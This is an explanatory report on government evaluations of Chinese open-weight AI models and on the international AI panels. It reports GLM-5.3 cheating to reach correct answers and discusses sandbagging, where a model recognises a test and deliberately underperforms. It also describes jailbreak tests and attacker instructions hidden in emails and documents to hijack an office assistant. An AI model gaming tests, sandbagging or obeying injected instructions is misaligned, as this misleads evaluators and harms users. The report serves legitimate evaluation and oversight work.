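Safeguard tests measure whether a model will help someone who shouldn't get help. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. For each model, it picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which stated no malicious purpose. An attacker could probably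 get help by leaving out the motive.

In the biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI scored only willingness and detail, not correctness, so a confident wrong answer counted as a safeguard failure even though it might have hindered an attacker.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 could be hijacked. It had the model work as an office assistant and hid an attacker's instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

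### Uplift studies

The tests described so far involve no human users, so they can't show how much a model would help a person. An uplift study measures this directly, usually with a randomised controlled trial like those used for medicines. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced CAISSI's draft guidance on the subject, SP 2400-801, on 24 November.

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a model would help a novice do dangerous work in a biology laboratory. It cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so it chooses a harmless procedure that needs similar skills. It recruits people with no laboratory training and randomly assigns them to two groups. The control group may use only the internet, while the other group may also use the model. Everyone gets the same amount of time, and judges decide who succeeded without knowing which group each person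 was in.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose common standards for such trials, based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They take four kinds of validity from an established framework and add a fifth principle about openness. Applied to the laboratory example, the five come to roughly this:

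- **Statistical validity.** The difference between the groups should be larger than chance would easily produce.
- **Internal validity.** The model, and nothing else, should have caused the difference. If the group with the model also had better equipment, the result would mean little.
- **Construct validity.** The harmless procedure should really need the skills that a dangerous one would.
- **External validity.** The result should hold for other people and places. Students who work for an afternoon may not tell us much about a determined group with a year to spare.
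- **Transparency and repeatability.** Other researchers should be able to check the study and run it again.

Now give the example some numbers. There are 40 people in each group. Eight succeed in the control group (20%) and 14 in the group with the model (35%), so the estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. To find the uncertainty, take each group's success rate, multiply it by the failure rate and divide by the number of people. Add the two results and take the square root:

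√(0.20 × 0.80 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.098

The standard error is about 9.8 points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about −4 to +34 points. The model may have helped a great deal or done slight harm.

With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would run from about 5 to 25 points, which is fairly good evidence of real uplift. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many people, and laboratory trials are expensive. The smaller study had too few people to tell whether there was uplift, so the fact that its range included zero does not show that the model was safe.

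The control group is also hard to set up. Search engines now give AI-written answers, and participants may use another model at home. If the control group has that kind of help, the study measures what the new model adds to existing AI, which may be small even when AI as a whole has made the task much easier. An institute could forbid the control group to use any AI, but people now normally have some access to it, so the comparison would be unrealistic. Either choice seems defensible, so the institute should say which one it made.

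### Why a raw score can mislead

Uncertainty matters just as much in tests without human participants. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4%, with standard errors of 2.9 and 3.0 points. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 9.1-point gap has a 95% range of about 1 to 17 points. Opus 4.8 is probably better at this kind of puzzle, but the difference could be small or large.

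That calculation assumes that the puzzles are a sample from a larger collection. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two measures that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions it could have been asked. A government nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because attackers won't limit themselves to the puzzles in CTF-Archive. Generalized accuracy is also more uncertain, because the questions chosen for the test might happen to suit one model. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while their generalized accuracy is too uncertain to rank them.

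Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields. It estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the questions as draws from a larger pool. When they tried it on 22 AI models and three well-known tests, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower ranges of uncertainty. The method needs more assumptions than averaging, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

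The method also reveals differences that don't show up in an average score. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, gives the example of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models scored about 83% on both. They tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, but were more likely to change their answers to the same logic question between attempts. This difference matters to people relying on a model because asking again may help with an inconsistent answer but won't help much with a consistent mistake.

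CAISI uses a simpler relative of this method, item response theory, to combine many tests into one score. Psychologists developed it for exams. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is one half. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would have odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% chance, and GPT-5.5 about 14 to 1, or 93%.

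This makes it possible to compare models that took somewhat different tests. But using one number for ability means assuming that a model good at mathematics is about equally good at hacking, which isn't always true.

No statistical model can correct for a change in the test itself. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment, with a margin of 0.9 points. About two weeks later, it scored 24% on the same benchmark in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The difference is small, but larger than the stated margin would suggest. The two teams probably ran the test with slightly different settings.

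### How far behind are the Chinese models?

CAISI and UK AISI both express the gap in months. They find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the Chinese one and count the time between the two releases. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2.

| Model | Institute | What it tested | Closest closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
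| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

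CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 is higher than UK AISI's range of four to seven mostly because the two institutes tested different subjects. CAISI's figure gives equal weight to hacking, programming, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, while UK AISI tested only hacking. For GLM-5.2, both institutes published a result for hacking alone, and they picked the same closed model.

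Task length explains much of the remaining difference. Both Chinese models did worse relative to closed models on the simulated network than on short tasks. UK AISI's headline range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek V4 was. On the network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

The institutes also set different token budgets. CAISI gave a model a million weighted tokens for each hacking puzzle, while UK AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The difference may matter less than one would expect, because when UK AISI repeated its test with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same closed models.

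The choice of tests made a much bigger difference. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with models only about two months older. CAISI found the larger gap partly because it included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which were not public. One of these, PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were nearly level on mathematics. A public test's questions may have been in a model's training data, so private tests are probably the better guide.

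A sceptic could reply that CAISI has a mandate to promote American AI and might choose tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, so it could not have picked them afterwards, but the set could still have favoured American models from the start. The agreement with UK AISI on GLM-5.2 is some reassurance, at least about hacking.

Both institutes' figures are also easy to misread. The four-month figure means that closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level four months before Z.ai released it. By its release, they had improved well beyond that level, as the gap on ExploitBench between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview shows. However, CAISI tested the closed models without their outer safeguards. An attacker can use GLM-5.2's full capabilities, but would have to get past those safeguards to do the same with Opus 4.8. For somebody defending a hospital's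 network, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the measured one.

The gap narrows further when price is considered. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4. CAISI found a much smaller price advantage when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap American model. V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the test.

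UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and by the end of September Anthropic thought that open models had largely matched that jump. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can build complete working attacks by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first to do. They also report that on 17 September CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

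Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open models look dangerous, but others also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Private evaluators, such as METR and the security firm Irregular, are a third source of tests. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

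"Twice as good" and "three out of 13" cannot be converted into months. Determining whether the gap has shrunk since June would require results from the same closed models on the same tasks.

### Where the tests fall short

Institutes often have little time to test a model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their results on 23 July. They could run only some of their hacking tests, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone. They called the assessment preliminary and gave the score a wider range of uncertainty than other models' scores had. Institutes can save time by preparing tests before a model arrives, but uplift studies are slow to run and may take longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. An institute may have to study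 an older model and guess how much more the new one would help.

Models can also find ways to score well without doing the task. GLM-5.3 cheated to get correct answers in some of Irregular's tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If testers miss this, they will overestimate the model's skill. A model's willingness to break rules to reach a goal is also a separate concern. CAISI makes cheating harder by keeping some of its tests private. In PortBench, it also scores the program with checks that the model can't see. Neither measure fully prevents cheating, so somebody still has to read the records of what the model did, which takes a long time when one attempt runs to millions of tokens.

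A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might refuse more often than usual, which would make its safeguards look stronger, or it might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Item response theory could help detect crude sandbagging, because a model that solved difficult hacking tasks but failed much easier ones would not fit the expected pattern. It would not detect a model that deliberately failed every task above a certain difficulty, because the results would look like those of a less capable model.

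Testers can also look for evidence inside the model. UK AISI has a Model Transparency team, and some of its work requires a model's weights. Anyone can do this kind of research on open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4, but for a closed model the institute needs the developer to agree to much deeper access than a capability test requires.

Testers can also underestimate a model by accident. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed, although removing them is easy once the weights are public. It therefore treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

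Finally, a model that can do something dangerous in a test may not cause harm outside it. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", an attack on a test network, in one of ten attempts. But the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

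Even one success in ten is worrying, because software can repeat the attack. UK AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. But on a real network, nine failed attacks might well alert the people defending it. To find out how much that matters, an institute has to build test networks with active defences, and UK AISI has since begun using a hardened one.

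## What are the international panels charged with, and who sits on them?

The UN Panel takes instructions from the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit, to which the British government invited about 30 countries, and Britain still supplies much of the report's staff.

### The UN Panel's rules

The Panel's rules are in resolution 79/325, which also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual meeting where the Panel presents its report. The UN General Assembly asked the Panel for "evidence-based scientific assessments" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. That covers almost any non-military topic, from crop forecasts to cyber-attacks.

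The assessments must also be non-prescriptive. The Panel may report, for example, that a certain safeguard often fails, but it may not tell governments to ban models that rely on it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies when they presented the first report in Geneva in July 2026, because they thought that doing so would politicise the Panel's work. But according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the Panel did name things that the world will need, such as incident reporting and more testing by independent bodies, and a minister could easily take these as recommendations.

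The 40 members serve for three years in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

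At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They first met in person in Madrid the following month.

The resolution contains no rules for how the UN Panel should draft a report or settle disagreements between its members. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles. In the IPCC, the climate panel, a plenary of all member states decides such rules. The UN Panel's members have to work them out themselves, and Britain's representative at the UN has urged them to publish what they decide.

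The Panel also depends on the UN for its staff. Oweke writes that governments did not want to hand the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, however, that office now coordinates the secretariat under Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's education and science agency, UNESCO. The secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

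The Assembly provided no new money, but it encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. The Panel's donors must contribute publicly. Fudan University lists the donors to the first report as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation.

The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's mandate during a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027, before the members' three-year terms end on 11 February 2029. By the time of the review, the Panel will probably have published only two annual reports, a preliminary one that its members wrote in about four months and a second in May 2027.

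### How the UN chose the members

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited experts in AI, in its uses in fields such as health and farming, and in related subjects such as law and ethics. Candidates had to apply in English. The work is unpaid. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 succeeded.

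Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates independently. He then recommended 40 of them to the General Assembly. The resolution required him to look for outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, but a nomination did not guarantee a place.

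This arrangement was a compromise. Oweke says developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over nominations and to give the Panel some guidance on how it was run. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that governments might use to influence the science. Under the compromise, governments could suggest names, Guterres chose the members, and governments could then accept or reject the list.

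The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows how he used that freedom. The 19 women and 21 men come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the US have two members each. Eight members are from African countries. Most are computer scientists, but the panel also includes a philosopher, a space-radiation physicist and an expert on children's rights. Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce), and no member works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Those four members' jobs have already raised questions about conflicts of interest.

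The limit on nationality applies to members' citizenship, not where they work, and the Panel's members work in fewer countries than they come from. Besides the two Americans, six members hold posts at universities in the United States, including the only Iranian, Hoda Heidari, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon. Princeton and ETH Zurich have two members each, the most that the rules allow. This concentration is hard to avoid when so much AI research takes place in a few countries, and somebody who grew up in Senegal and runs a laboratory at Princeton may understand both places well.

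### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 in a single vote on the whole list, and recorded the vote only because the United States asked it to. 117 states voted in favour, the US and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

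The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected on grounds of sovereignty. She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

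The Panel cannot regulate anything, so this is wrong as a description of its powers. It is more persuasive as a prediction that the Panel's findings will lead to pressure for international rules, and Guterres has given the Americans some reason to expect that. When he launched the Panel's first report on 1 July, he told governments "Do not wait" and warned that they would have less say in the outcome if AI advanced without shared rules (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He was speaking for himself and not for the Panel, but many people will associate his views with it.

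The American objection also came late. The Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote, which means that no country, including the US, asked for one. The US did request a vote on another matter at the same meeting, cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

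The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records supporters' various reasons for backing the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (the developing countries' bloc) and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance, and said that AI could improve public services, education and health. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) as a core issue. The EU and Britain put more weight on scientific independence, arguing that the Panel would have no legitimacy without it. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary governance alone.

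These hopes are compatible, but they could lead governments to judge the same report very differently. An excellent chapter on whether people might lose control of advanced models would satisfy the British government but be of little use to one that mainly wanted to know how to train nurses to use a diagnostic tool.

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote on its members because of one nominee, Andrei Neznamov. Russia had nominated Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state, and Ukraine's representative saw a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 nominees together, so Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the others.

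The US still has some part in the process despite losing the vote. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on the Panel as individuals. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the Geneva meeting in July and emphasised adoption and economic growth. The main effect of US opposition is probably that the Panel can't count on the American government to help it get information from American developers.

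### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit, and no treaty or UN resolution has ever backed it. Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country Britain invited to Bletchley can nominate one person to the panel, as can the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

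Governments choose people from very different jobs to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*. In July 2025 the UK government's list of advisers included Canada's chief science adviser, Sony's chief technology officer (for Japan) and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The UN nominated Gill, whose office now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. The advisers comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries, but they do not write the report.

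The chair has the final say. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which date from the first report, Bengio decides what to cover, appoints the writers and settles the wording. A dispute goes through these steps:

1. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the advisers to agree.
2. If they can't, Bengio decides what the report will say.
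3. The advisers see a nearly final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have a dissenting view included in a footnote or an appendix.

If China's adviser thought a passage on open-weight models was unfair, the adviser could argue against it and then insist on a footnote, but could not have it removed. Governments have much more power in the IPCC, where they approve the summary for policymakers before publication. Bengio's authority makes the Safety Report quicker to finish and harder for any one country to weaken, but governments have less reason to feel bound by a text they never approved.

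The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing research institute. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list a team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities and research groups. They and Bengio had full discretion over the content. None of them worked for a company that builds frontier models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts, as did civil society groups and a separate set of senior scientists. On the UN Panel, by contrast, employees of Google DeepMind and Meta are full members and share responsibility for the text.

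The secretariat has nine people from UK AISI and five from Mila, the AI institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would provide the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home. A year later UK AISI was still providing it, and the British state owned the copyright in the new edition of the report. Britain does not control what the report says, but the report would be in difficulty if Britain stopped supporting it.

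### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The countries included Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. The United States was not among them, although it had a nominee as recently as the previous July. Bengio said the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

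It isn't clear why. The reasons Lovelace gave nine days after the Safety Report's publication don't fit it well, because the UN does not run the report and one of America's closest allies pays for much of the work. The Trump administration may have disliked the content or wanted fewer international commitments of any kind.

Backing the report commits a government to very little. A country can nominate an adviser without endorsing the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of the governments that back it. Despite the American withdrawal, several of the writers work at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other American universities.

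### Two panels led by the same scientist

Bengio now leads both efforts, although he shares the chair at the UN. The table compares them.

| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | General Assembly resolution | Agreement among the countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Scope | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
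| Who writes | 40 members from 37 countries, whom the Assembly appointed | More than 30 writers, whom the chair appointed |
| Role of governments | Nominate candidates; vote on the list | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Disagreements | No rule in the resolution | The chair decides; advisers can record dissent |
| US government | Voted against | Did not back the 2026 edition |
| From founding decision to first publication | About 21 months | About 6 months |

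The large difference in speed came from diplomacy. Governments agreed in September 2024 to have a UN panel, then took 17 months to settle its rules and appoint its members. The members published a preliminary report within four months of their first meeting, a little faster than Bengio's team did after Bletchley. Both were much faster than the IPCC, whose assessments take six to seven years. Oweke points out that the IPCC's long cycle gives reviewers time to check drafts thoroughly, so a faster schedule leaves less time for review.

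The Safety Report and the UN Panel overlap in scope, though less than they did. The 2025 Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on frontier risks, partly to complement the UN Panel, which had not yet met when they made the decision. The UN Panel also covers frontier risks, however, and both now deal with cyber-attacks, jobs and human autonomy. The division of subjects will be more sensible once the UN Panel publishes its planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work.

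The UN Panel offers governments much that the Safety Report does not. It covers AI's benefits, which matter most to many poorer countries, as well as harms that Bengio's Safety Report team left out. It also includes experts from 17 countries that had no nominee of their own on the Safety Report's advisory panel, among them Russia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa. Any of the UN's 193 members can question the Panel's co-chairs in the General Assembly, whereas a country that Britain did not invite to Bletchley has no formal way to comment on the Safety Report.

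The Safety Report is more useful than the UN Panel's work to an official deciding, for example, how a national cyber agency should prepare for the next generation of models. The report can focus on a few dangers, while the UN Panel's 40 unpaid members also have to cover farming, schools and human rights. Bengio can also change the report's scope or recruit a specialist without asking governments to amend a resolution.

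Having the same person in charge should help the two avoid duplicating each other's work, but it also makes their agreement less informative. At a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues in July 2026, AI policy experts saw views on AI's risks converging across international forums, in part because the two reports raised similar issues. Agreement between separate groups would be strong evidence for their view, but these groups share Bengio, as well as Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who are senior advisers to the Safety Report and members of the UN Panel. Balaraman Ravindran, another member of the UN Panel, was India's adviser to the Safety Report in 2025.

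Bengio is the only one of the Safety Report's writers who sits on the UN Panel, and Ressa and the other 38 members were free to disagree with him. Even so, a government should give the two reports rather less weight than two independent opinions.

### What neither panel can do

The two panels work only from existing research. They cannot test unreleased models, and they have no agreements with developers like those that give national institutes early access.

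The panels also cannot demand data from companies. The UN Panel's members from Google DeepMind and Meta serve as individuals, so they have no duty to share what their employers know and are probably under contract not to. Companies that review drafts of the Safety Report don't have to show its writers anything in return. Both panels can study the break-ins of summer 2026 because the developers disclosed them. If OpenAI had not done so, Bengio could not have obtained its records through his post on either panel.

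Neither panel can bind governments, which are free to ignore even a worrying report, and the US has not endorsed the process.

The United Nations nevertheless describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". It can warn governments that don't follow the research closely, which is most of them, but only about dangers that others have already found and made public.

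## How do the panels reach their findings?

Both panels work from other people's published research, so the quality of their findings depends on which studies they choose and how carefully they weigh them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in some detail. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) gives a shorter account. The panels follow the same basic steps but differ a good deal in how they use outside reviewers and handle disagreement.

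### From scope to sign-off

An evidence synthesis starts with a choice of questions. Bengio's team asked what general-purpose AI can do, what new risks it poses and how people can manage them. They covered only risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, where the evidence is most limited and a careful review helps most. The UN Panel had much less freedom to narrow its scope because the General Assembly gave it a broad mandate. Its members picked the issues they thought most pressing and sorted them into seven domains.

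The writers then need a cut-off date for evidence so that they can finish. Bengio's team used evidence published before December 2025, and BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the team's publication date as 3 February 2026. The UN Panel states no cut-off, but it cites a news story from 1 June, a month before publication. Its report was therefore more current, but its members had little time to check the latest material.

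The Safety Report's writers worked under two lead writers and three chapter leads. The UN Panel's 40 members wrote their report in the three months after their first meeting. They met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times. Three staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing, and answered to the Panel on content.

The hard part of drafting is deciding what conflicting studies mean. The two reports, for example, interpret the evidence on jobs differently. The UN Panel notes that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It concludes that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions. But Bengio and colleagues also cite an American study that found no effect on overall employment, so the contrast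 may reflect the difference between young workers and the whole workforce more than any difference between countries. Their reading is more convincing because it compares studies from the same country.

Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report. A full draft then went to government-nominated advisers, a group of senior scientists, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. The UN Panel describes no such review and presents its report as a basis for consulting outside experts later.

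In the UN report, the Panel writes that an AI health assistant was 93% accurate at first-line triage (deciding what care a patient needs), against 85% for a foreign rival, but does not name the product. The Panel's source is a magazine article about an assistant from the health business of Sberbank, Neznamov's employer. Nothing in the report connects him with the passage, but an outside reviewer would probably have asked the Panel to name the company and find a stronger source.

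The panels also treat disagreement differently. The UK government's procedures for the Safety Report require it to explain where and why experts disagree, and let advisers record dissent. The UN Panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That makes the report easier to publish, but it does not record who disagreed with what.

Bengio is responsible for the final text of the Safety Report, although a disclaimer says that it does not necessarily represent even his views. The UN Panel's members share responsibility for their text.

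### What the UN Panel found

According to the web page for the United Nations' *Preliminary Report*, the Panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The table gives a finding from each of the seven domains.

| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| Science and trajectories of AI | The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. |
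| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. |
| Economy | Some forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Others have it raising GDP by 5–7%. |
| Security, systems and environment | AI's use of energy and water is growing, but there is no standard way to measure it across a system's life. |
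| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training made AI models up to 51% more persuasive, and their false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | About 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. |
| Management, governance and reliability | There are more than 40 types of governance instrument, but people rarely measure whether they work. |

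The Panel also found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%.

The Panel's main point about benefits is that access to AI is not enough. The screening in India saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who used an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, and those who used a tutoring version that gave hints did 127% better. When the researchers later tested the students without AI, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than those who had never had it. The practice scores had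 not shown this harm, which the tutoring version largely avoided.

Language is another barrier. AI works well in only a few of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The International AI Safety Report has much less on such problems, which for many governments are more pressing than any problem with frontier AI.

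The Panel also acknowledges that it does not know whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how much AI raises the risk that somebody will deliberately cause a pandemic.

### Tracing two claims to their sources

The figure of four to seven months comes from METR, a private evaluator. METR measures tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them, and tracks the longest tasks that AI agents can complete. A chart in the United Nations report gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier years and 4.6 months since October 2024. The range therefore reflects an older, slower rate and a newer, faster one, rather than a margin of error.

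The difference matters more than it seems to. If agents can now do tasks of length L and the doubling time is d months, then after t months they can do tasks of length

L × 2^(t/d)

Starting from one hour, two years of doubling every seven months gives about 11 hours, or a day and a half of work. Doubling every four months gives 64 hours, or eight working days.

METR's work supports the Panel's claim well because the claim covers only "certain software tasks". It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, where success is often harder to check. The Panel leaves out how often an agent must succeed for a task to count. This matters because an agent that finishes a long task half the time is far less useful than one that nearly always does.

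The Panel adds that, if the trend continues, agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. UN News' public summary, *‘The science is here’*, gives the forecast without this condition.

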